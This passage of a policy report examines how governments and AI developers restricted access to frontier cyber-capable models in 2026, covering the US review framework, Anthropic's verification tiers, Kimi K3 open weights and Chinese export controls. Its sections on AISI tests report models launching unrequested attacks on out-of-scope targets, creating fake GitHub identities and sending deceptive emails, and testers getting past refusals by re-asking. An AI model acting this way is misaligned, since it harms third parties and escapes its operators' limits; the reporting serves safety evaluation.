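Neither side published criteria. OpenAI did not say what kinds of organisations were on the list, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. A bank in Paris, for example, could not tell whether it had failed a test, whether officials had excluded all foreigners, or whether a competitor in Frankfurt had got in. OpenAI complained that this kind of process keeps the best tools from "global partners who need them" and said it should not become the long-term default.

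The models' measured abilities did not obviously explain the limit. In OpenAI's tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. It therefore stayed below "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI's second reason for the phased release was that such tests cannot cover every way of combining a model with other tools.

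The restriction ended on 9 July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public after getting what it called a green light from the government. Ordinary customers, including foreign ones, had waited 13 days. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman spent that time in a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

### The framework that companies had to memorise

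The White House presented the finished review process to selected companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it. Most of what is known comes from people who attended. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the process covers closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks", but does not clearly define either phrase. During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials from various agencies carry out the review.

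Limiting employees' access makes some sense as a safety measure. Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that companies use unreleased models internally, which earlier proposals for regulation often overlooked.

Companies had trouble following the rules they had agreed to. At the August meeting, the White House did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, and a month later the companies were essentially working from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source described the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". That may be clear enough for OpenAI's next flagship, which everyone knows is a frontier model, but it is much less helpful to a smaller developer whose model is nearly as good.

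It is not publicly known whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not reply to Axios's inquiry.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out on 3 September, was the first model to reach the Critical level that Sol had stayed below. OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, September 2026). The ordinary version went first to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI said in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get it "over the coming days".

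The ordinary version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The Paris bank could therefore expect to use Astra for new code within days, but also expect it to refuse to attack the bank's payment software. OpenAI and the government had limited who could use GPT-5.6 at all, whereas the main limit on Astra was what most users could do with it. Some commentators had expected this kind of capability tiering between countries, but here it applied between vetted and unvetted users.

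At least one foreign government body had access to Astra before the public did. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 6.3%. These results expose a weakness in any system of approved customers, because an honest tester who passes every check can still set off an attack on a third party.

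The same had already happened outside a simulation in July, when the institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with key classifiers off and internet access on. It counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Nolan reports that the models created fake GitHub identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute's access may have lapsed later, since Zvi Mowshowitz's mid-October newsletter, *AI #190*, listed the news that it had "regained" access.

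### The White House Accord and Anthropic's access tiers

On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge. The companies did not agree on a common auditor or test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon resell other companies' frontier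 models.

The accord adds little for foreign customers because its four commitments cover how a company checks its models, not which customers it serves. It might help them indirectly, because if auditors found a model's safeguards adequate, the company would have a stronger case the next time an official wanted to withdraw it. The signatories also expect that their standards may later become law.

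Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). By early December, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI had begun to allow some form of embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company.

On 6 October, Anthropic replaced its private list of partners with an application process, which was the more useful change for foreign customers. Its help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), describes three tiers, each with access to the newest Mythos models.

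| Tier | Meant for | Most users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, independent researchers | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Firms and in-house teams that test security by attacking it | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Teams testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | 25 | None |

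The Paris bank could apply for the first tier with its business registration number and a description of its security work. That tier would let it check whether a suspected flaw in its payment software is real. It would need Red Team Access to run mock attacks on that software. To apply, it could submit the cybersecurity section of its annual report and show that its testers hold recognised certificates. It would also have to adopt security controls, such as replacing passwords with logins that are harder to steal, and would normally have to let Anthropic keep its data. The published criteria include no nationality requirement.

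Glasswing's existing members move to the top tier. Anthropic reviews every application for that tier "in collaboration with the US government". An organisation such as SWIFT, the bank messaging cooperative, might apply. American officials would then take part in deciding whether it could use the strongest available tools to test a system on which European banks depend.

### How much a head start is worth

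Supporters of staged access want defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them. Simon Willison, the developer who logged the June shutdown, defended Anthropic's April decision on these grounds as an outsider. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare.

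Much of the benefit also reaches people who never get the model. Once the Linux maintainers fix a flaw, the Paris bank can install the same update as JPMorganChase. Organisations without access gain less for software that only they use. JPMorganChase could start checking its own payment code in April, but nobody in Glasswing was going to check the Paris bank's.

By the start of June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, or roughly 180 a day if they all began on 7 April. To keep up, they and the maintainers would have had to verify flaws and write and distribute fixes at the same rate. Anthropic says this work, rather than the search for flaws, is now the bottleneck in cybersecurity. If so, giving the model to another hundred organisations would mainly add to the backlog of unfixed flaws, unless those organisations also bring engineers to write the fixes.

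The head start was also short. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. On 26 June, 80 days after Glasswing began, OpenAI reported that Sol was "competitive with" Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, while generating about a third as much text. This is one benchmark, run by a competitor, and OpenAI released Sol with safeguards, but the result suggests that a private release gives a head start of a few months at best. That is enough time to patch widely used software that updates itself, but probably too little to patch a hospital's ten-year-old scanner.

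### Secret rules, private lists and government pressure

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington nonprofit that wants enforceable AI rules, objected in August that the framework cannot protect the public if only technology companies have seen it. The administration has a fair reason to keep the benchmark itself secret, because if it published a test of hacking ability, developers could train their models to score low on it and attackers would learn which abilities to look for. But this does not justify hiding the rest of the framework. The government could explain how it chooses partners without revealing any test questions, and Anthropic's application page shows what such an explanation might look like.

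Critics of the GPT-5.6 preview complained that a rejected company had nowhere to appeal. This hardly mattered in that case, because the preview lasted only 13 days and an ordinary appeal would have taken longer. The lack of an appeal matters more for Anthropic's tiers, which are meant to last. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, and if it qualifies for a lower tier, it gets that access while it waits. But Anthropic also judges the second application, and no outside body can overrule its decisions, including any decision to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

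Private lists also invite favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools, which gives them power over the whole security industry. Several of Glasswing's first partners also sell Anthropic computing power or cloud services. Anthropic can answer that these companies run software used by billions of people, so any sensible list would include them. It has also steadily widened access, from about 50 organisations in April to an October programme whose lowest tier was open to applications from independent researchers with a passport. A separate fund offers $35 million of credits to organisations that help secure open-source software, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. This is a good answer for security firms, but it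 came six months late for other banks, because JPMorganChase had the model all that time.

The favouritism may extend to developers. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source laboratories fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models, and companies that publish their weights do not know whether they may submit a model. But a developer outside the framework avoids the 30-day review, which could matter more than approval to a small company trying to catch up.

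The most serious doubt is whether any of this is voluntary. According to The Decoder, Lutnick phoned Altman with a warning even after OpenAI had told senior officials about its plan for a limited release. Altman knew that, less than two weeks earlier, Lutnick had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, calls the result an informal licensing regime. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

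OpenAI defends its cooperation as the quickest way to reach the public, and the record supports this. OpenAI had all its customers on GPT-5.6 after 13 days, without a threat of prosecution, while Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for about 18 days after they had started using it. A delay before launch also disrupts a foreign company much less than a withdrawal afterwards, because the company has not yet built anything on the model. But this argument works only because the alternative is so much worse. It explains why a company would give in to pressure, but does not make the request voluntary.

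A law could replace the pressure with rules that companies can read in advance. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to run reviews in public, where people can question them. Amodei published a second essay around the start of December on what AI legislation should include. Public civilian review would answer most of the American objections. It would help the Paris bank only if the law also covered how officials treat customers abroad, who were largely absent from the argument over GPT-5.6.

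## Kimi K3 and Chinese open-weight models as a substitute

If Washington or an American developer delays a foreign customer's access to a model, the customer can look for one that neither controls. On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. As section 1 explained, nobody else can switch off a copy that the Paris bank runs on its own machines. Whether this would free the bank from both producer states depends on how good the copy is and who decides whether there will be a better one.

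### The British and American tests of K3

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported on Kimi K3 when Moonshot had not yet published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, the capability that prompted the June order.

The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. An early milestone is crashing V8. Later ones are reading and writing its memory at will, and controlling the order in which it executes instructions. The last is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

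K3 scored 32% at hacking, ahead of the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, at 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution in 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it in 20 on average, so K3's whole score came from partial progress. A model that succeeds 7% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 41 tasks, so K3 may be able to complete such attacks occasionally.

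The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. Breaking into it takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. The testers gave each model initial access to the network and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps measures the gap better.

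These results have several limits. The network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built route to the target. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the testers could run only a few of their evaluations, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. CAISI belongs to the department that sent the June letter, and that department had some interest in showing that American models were far ahead. But the British institute shared the work, and anyone can now rerun a public benchmark on public weights.

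The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which an ordinary customer can't do. For the Paris bank, this is the most important limitation of the tests. With its safeguards on, Fable 5 would have refused to look for holes in the bank's payment software, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers therefore did not compare the bank's actual options, K3 and a restricted American model.

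### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated the gap in months by matching each open model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well. It tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks including The Last Ones. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February on the short tasks and Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on the networks. It concluded that open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

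That range understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the two open models in the study, lagged. It trailed by five months on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when it was new. However, at advertised prices, a full attempt at the network cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Opus model.

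AISI warned that its results covered only hacking, and did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Qian is more sceptical of Chinese progress on general ability, arguing in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Epoch AI's index of overall capabilities has consistently shown China "nowhere close to catching up".

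K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, came out in late October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training added at the end. The blog reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Developers can choose which results to put first, and K3.1 Pro did much worse than Opus 5.5 on Program Bench, another coding test, scoring 31.5% against 65%, according to the full table in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*.

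A ranking by Arena, which runs public comparisons of AI models, is harder for a developer to cherry-pick. Arena based it on signs such as complaints, corrections and failed commands in more than 17,500 real sessions. K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall, behind only closed models. The gap may be smaller in a bank's own line of business. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark.

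Chinese and American models have both improved quickly at hacking. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, close to the average for American models in July, although Moonshot and the two governments may have run the test differently. But by October, Moonshot's own table listed Opus 5.5 at 91% and Astra at 100%.

AISI then built a much harder network called Zero Energy, with automated protection on its computers and no planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a faulty router gave them a better start than intended. Even so, a lag of a few months can now determine whether a model can break into a hardened network.

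### What Beijing restricts, and what it has only proposed

China's Commerce Ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. It added some algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok. On 16 October 2026 it proposed 40 more entries, 23 of which concern AI.

Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export a large model's weights, or the unpublished technology behind it, if the model met any of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists the tests: at least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or usage.

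The first threshold is the same as the one in the American AI Diffusion Rule, but by ChinaTalk's count no Chinese model had reached it by 20 October. The largest training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations. K3.1 Pro's design helps to explain why. It is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case about 104 billion out of 2.8 trillion. Only the weights in use cost arithmetic, so by the rule of thumb from section 2, reaching the threshold would take:

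10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^14 tokens

That is 160 trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as in the example in section 2. The parameter test counts all the weights, so it covers K3 and three other Chinese models. A developer could keep a model just under 2 trillion parameters, but the model would still meet the top-ten test if it were good enough.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* says the draft's licence requirement would apply to models trained on "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. ChinaTalk does not give this as a condition. The Straits Times still names K3 as a model the draft would cover. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the draft would also ban outright the export of core technology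 of models trained on key sensitive national data.

The ministry says it does not want to end open publication. In a statement carried by etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026), its spokesperson promised automatic licences for open-source releases, which would be granted almost as soon as the company filed. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, including K3's weights. They also would not cover use of a restricted model through an API, an app or a website, because no technology leaves China. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but an automatic licence would be available if the Chinese company owned the servers. If Moonshot kept its next model private and wanted to install it in the Paris bank's own data centre, it would probably need an ordinary licence.

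The only requirement that took effect immediately, on 16 October, was that companies register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to publishing weights. The remaining proposals were open for comment until 15 November, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*. ChinaTalk pointed out that the exemption for public technology gave companies a reason to publish large models before the rules became final. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, as it had promised in October.

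The idea that Beijing will withhold future models is still a prediction. Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think it could change its mind if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Chinese companies have gained users and trust abroad by publishing their weights, and stopping would put both at risk. But the draft would give the ministry a convenient way to withhold models, because officials who issue automatic licences can also stop issuing them. The draft also includes extra help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so China may end up with favoured countries of its own.

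### The American argument about Chinese weights

In July, the worry in the United States was that K3 would be too easy to get. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought it could narrow the American lead to "weeks". Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, quotes a post by Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who criticised the approval process for GPT-5.6 and was by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball argued that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was at least partly joking when he subtitled his report on AISI's findings "The cyber-eschaton cometh", a reference to the end of the world (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*).

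Both men work for companies that sell access to closed models and lose business to a free model that is nearly as good, which is a reason to discount their language. But AISI, which sells no models, also describes the release of highly capable hacking models as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". Qian, who quotes him, says that several people in Washington told her they wanted stricter export controls and measures against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. These measures would slow the next Chinese model but would not affect those already published. She objects that nobody could tell her how large a lead would be enough.

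American users could still download the newest Chinese weights in November. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). BIS's rule on rented chips, issued later that month, may make the next Kimi harder to train, but it does not prohibit a French bank from running the current one.

### What each government could still stop

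Users often run open-weight models on somebody else's servers, so a Kimi user may not have a copy of the model. The table shows what each government could do to the Paris bank if it were willing to use its full power over companies in its own country.

| What the bank relies on | What Beijing could stop | What Washington could stop |
|---|---|---|
| A copy on its own machines | Nothing | Nothing directly; it could restrict new American chips |
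| A Chinese open-weight model on an American cloud | Very little | The service, through an order to the cloud company |
| The same model on a European cloud | Very little directly, though it could press the developer over the licence | New American chips for the host |
| Moonshot's own API | The service, through an order to Moonshot | Nothing directly, though sanctions could scare customers away |
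| The next version | Its publication | Some of the computing power needed to train it |

The second row matters because American cloud companies already sell Chinese models, including Amazon, which offers Z.AI's. If the US government told Amazon to drop them, customers would lose them as suddenly as they lost Fable 5, but anyone could run the same weights somewhere else, which was not possible with Fable 5.

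Moonshot's API can also fail for ordinary commercial reasons. Krywko reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after K3's launch because it ran out of computing capacity. A bank using the API would also send its code to a Chinese company, which only replaces the risk of American surveillance with the risk of Chinese surveillance.

US sanctions on Moonshot could affect even a bank that has its own copy of Kimi K3. The model would keep working, but a bank that does business in dollars would probably consult its lawyers before using it again.

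A bank that wants to avoid models from both producer states can also use one developed closer to home. Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its model Large 4 in the same week as K3.1 Pro. The bank would still need chips to run it, but they need not be American, since Huawei supported K3.1 Pro on its own chips from the first day, according to IT之家's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署* (2026).

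### Safeguards, provenance and the licence

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve its filters and close accounts, but whoever runs a downloaded model is responsible for these jobs. Some safeguards are in the weights because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, but a user can often reverse this with some further training. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again. A model that agrees to attack the Paris bank's payment software would help both the bank and anyone who wanted to rob it.

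Moonshot tried to reduce this risk in K3.1 Pro by removing hacking-related data from its training. It said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the published version solved 81% of the problems on one of Moonshot's internal hacking tests, against 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. The reduction is modest, and K3.1 Pro's ExploitBench score is still more than double what the two governments measured for K3. Moonshot kept the model's general coding skill, and much of hacking is coding. One developer's restraint also does little if its rivals do not share it, and Moonshot lists a DeepSeek model at 85.7% on the same internal test.

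The bank would also know little about how its model was made. Moonshot publishes the weights, but ChinaTalk notes that Chinese developers generally keep their training data and code private. With the weights, the bank can test the model in as many situations as it likes, but a hidden weakness might appear only in one that nobody tested. Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says that Chinese models may also come with content controls that suit the state. In her view, African governments that swap American models for Chinese ones get "a choice between two foreign dependencies".

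Some of the risk does not depend on bad intentions. In its release notes for K3, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, Moonshot warns that the model may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous, and recommends explicit limits on what it may do. A bank should take that seriously before giving the model access to a payment system.

K3.1 Pro's licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model for free, with two conditions. A company that offers it to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Metro Libre's account suggests that the first condition would not affect a bank that uses the model only internally. However, a large European cloud company could lose its right to sell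 the service if Moonshot refused to sign an agreement.

### Encryption controls in the 1990s

People who doubt that governments can control AI models often point to encryption. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Knowledge of how to build it spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. Skeptics conclude that no government can control software that anyone can copy for almost nothing.

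Copying was only part of the reason the controls ended. Abdillahi argues that open-source alternatives made them hard to enforce, that European governments applied pressure together, and that American companies wanted the foreign sales. If Europe had been content and the companies had nothing to lose, the controls might have lasted much longer even with many illegal copies in circulation, because businesses, especially banks, cannot easily run on software they obtained illegally.

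While the controls lasted, American companies sold foreigners deliberately weakened products or left foreign markets. In the mid-1990s, web browsers for export typically protected a connection with a 40-bit secret key, while the American version used 128 bits. A computer that tried a million keys a second could test all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys in under 13 days, but it would need around 10^25 years to test every 128-bit key. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke the export version in eight days, mostly with idle computers at his workplace.

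Some of the harm outlasted the controls, because many programs kept supporting the weak export keys to communicate with old software. In 2015, about fifteen years after the government relaxed the rules, researchers showed that an attack known as FREAK could trick many websites and browsers into using those keys, even when both sides supported much stronger ones. The controls did fail, as the sceptics say, but they lasted long enough to weaken security for foreign customers and eventually for Americans too.

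The encryption case is a good guide to what would happen if a government tried to recall K3, because copies already exist outside its control, but it is much less useful for predicting what would happen with an unpublished model. A programmer in the 1990s could read a paper and write strong encryption on an ordinary computer, whereas reproducing the next Kimi from a paper would take thousands of chips and a large research team. If Beijing stopped the next release, the Paris bank would still have its old copy. But a model that was four to seven months behind at release would be sixteen to nineteen months behind after a year without a successor.

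## National policy: what the UAE, the European Union, the United Kingdom and India have secured

A government that fears losing access to both American models and the next Chinese release can fund its own model. The United Arab Emirates, the European Union, the United Kingdom and India are all spending public money on domestic AI, though they have bought rather different things. None has a model that matches the leading American ones, and all rely heavily on American chips.

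### What it costs to keep up with the frontier

Developers seldom publish what they spend, so outsiders have to estimate it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that training a 2026 frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. Chips and related hardware account for about half to two-thirds of a model's development cost, and research staff for a quarter to a half.

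The best-known estimates of training costs are amortised, which means that they spread the price of the chips over their working life and count only the share used to train the model. A country starting from nothing has to buy the chips outright. A cluster of 100,000 chips, which Woodward and Rogoyski treat as the normal unit of frontier computing in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion.

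According to Epoch AI figures that they cite, the cost of a frontier training run has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 and 3.5 times a year since 2020. Meanwhile, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for any fixed level of ability about every eight months. Suppose a frontier model costs $300 million to train today. A year from now:

same ability: $300 million × (1/2)^(12/8) ≈ $106 million

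new frontier: $300 million × 2.4 to 3.5 ≈ $720 million to $1.05 billion

A country that waits a year pays about a third of the original price, but by then the leaders are spending seven to ten times as much as it is. The leaders also have better algorithms, which they use to train a stronger model instead of a cheaper one. Both trends are based on past data, and spending may grow more slowly as developers run short of power, capital and training data. Cheaper chips would reduce the $106 million further.

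A bigger problem for a country that waits is that Moonshot releases models with last year's abilities for free. AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months at hacking. A government that spends $106 million to be twelve months behind may therefore get a weaker model than it could download for free. A national model needs some other justification, such as a language that foreign developers neglect, training data that officials can inspect, or a team that could train the next version if the United States and China both withheld their models.

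### The four programmes side by side

Most of the money in this table is promised rather than spent. CNAS warns that disclosed totals for such projects mix announced plans, signed contracts and money already paid out, because governments do not consistently separate them.

| | Money | Computing power | Models | Who abroad could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | About $148 billion since early 2024, reportedly, including investments abroad | More than 4,000 top Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi's government cloud; plans for a 5-gigawatt campus | Falcon (open-weight) | Washington, through chip exports and American cloud companies |
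| EU | Target of €200 billion | Public supercomputers; plans for four or five "gigafactories" | Mistral's, from a private company | Washington, through chip exports and American cloud companies |
| UK | £2 billion for public computing, £1.1 billion for hardware and £500 million for companies, possibly overlapping | Isambard-AI, about 5 megawatts; plans for a larger machine in 2030 | Lumen Sovereign, still in development in late October | Washington, through chip exports |
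| India | $1.1 billion for the IndiaAI Mission | Public clusters, including a supercomputer that the UAE financed | Sarvam and Param2 | Washington, through chip exports and Amazon's cloud |

The last column covers only the national programme. All four still use American frontier models, which the US government can withdraw, as it did in June.

### United Arab Emirates: as close to the frontier as Washington allows

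The UAE's agreement with the United States covers a 5-gigawatt campus, with a thousand times the power of Britain's Isambard-AI. At nearly $40 billion a gigawatt, the finished campus would cost almost $200 billion. That is more than the country has reportedly invested in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, so foreign partners will presumably pay for much of it.

CNAS lists one much smaller part, the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, as operational, with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and a budget of $3.54 billion. That is up to $885,000 a chip, while Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a large cluster imply $30,000 to $50,000. Most of the budget must therefore be for something else, probably software and services over several years.

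Oracle, an American company, operates the Abu Dhabi cloud. The cloud keeps sensitive government data inside the emirate, which was one of the project's main aims. But Oracle has to obey US government orders, so the emirate has firmer control over where its data is stored than over whether the service keeps running.

The UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for chips and, for some Emirati buyers, the July exemption from chip licences. Washington can still withdraw that exemption.

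The Falcon models are the part of the programme that no foreign government can withdraw, because their developer has published the weights. Falcon has not met every Emirati need, though. CNAS counts the UAE among the countries with a project built on Qwen, the open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The UAE could use Qwen by downloading the weights, without cooperating with anyone in China.

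### European Union: gigafactories and the question of whose cloud to buy

The EU's InvestAI programme aims to "mobilise" €200 billion in public and private investment. The plan includes four or five gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each, or about 500,000 in total if five are built. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Colossus 2, the American data centre of Elon Musk's AI company, already has about 550,000 chips, with a million planned. European industry also pays roughly twice the American price for electricity, which raises the cost of every training run.

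Europe's current public supercomputers vary widely in size. Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, while a €25 million addition to France's Adastra has 112 chips from AMD, another American company. Spain is building 1HealthAI, a health research centre, on a budget of $97.1 million. These machines help researchers and smaller companies, but they would be of little use to the Paris bank if it lost its American model one evening and needed a replacement by the next morning.

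Europe's best-known models come from Mistral, a private French company, rather than from an EU programme. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) summarises a September report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which found that the strongest open models were overwhelmingly Chinese and ranked Mistral Medium 3.5 below them. Mistral has since released a larger model, Large 4. Medium 3.5's licence restricts some commercial use according to revenue, so a large European company cannot assume it may use the model freely.

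The EU can also use its laws and its own purchasing. In April 2025 the European Commission announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, meant to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. In October 2025 it opened a tender worth up to €180 million for cloud services for EU institutions, and said it would judge bidders partly on their exposure to foreign law. The protection such rules give a buyer depends on what they count as European.

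American companies have adapted quickly. According to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*, an investor research page, Amazon launched a European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, and Microsoft sells governments a version of its cloud that runs without an outside connection. Amazon's service would probably satisfy a procurement rule that requires only that data stay in Europe, but Amazon is still subject to American law, including the CLOUD Act of 2018. Chatham House, a London think tank, explains that this act lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to provide data, and that it is one reason middle powers want their own clouds.

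A rule requiring European ownership would exclude Amazon, but the European company that won the contract would probably still use Nvidia chips. Microsoft's disconnected product is harder to classify, because it is American but Microsoft could not switch it off remotely. The US government could still stop updates and support. For a ministry that mainly fears a sudden cut-off, this product might be safer than a European cloud service that sends questions to an American model.

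### United Kingdom: a 5-megawatt supercomputer and a national model

Britain's public AI computing power grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (billions of billions of operations per second) in the year after the government published its AI plan in January 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute much of the growth to Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. The government has committed £2 billion to reach twenty times the original capacity by 2030.

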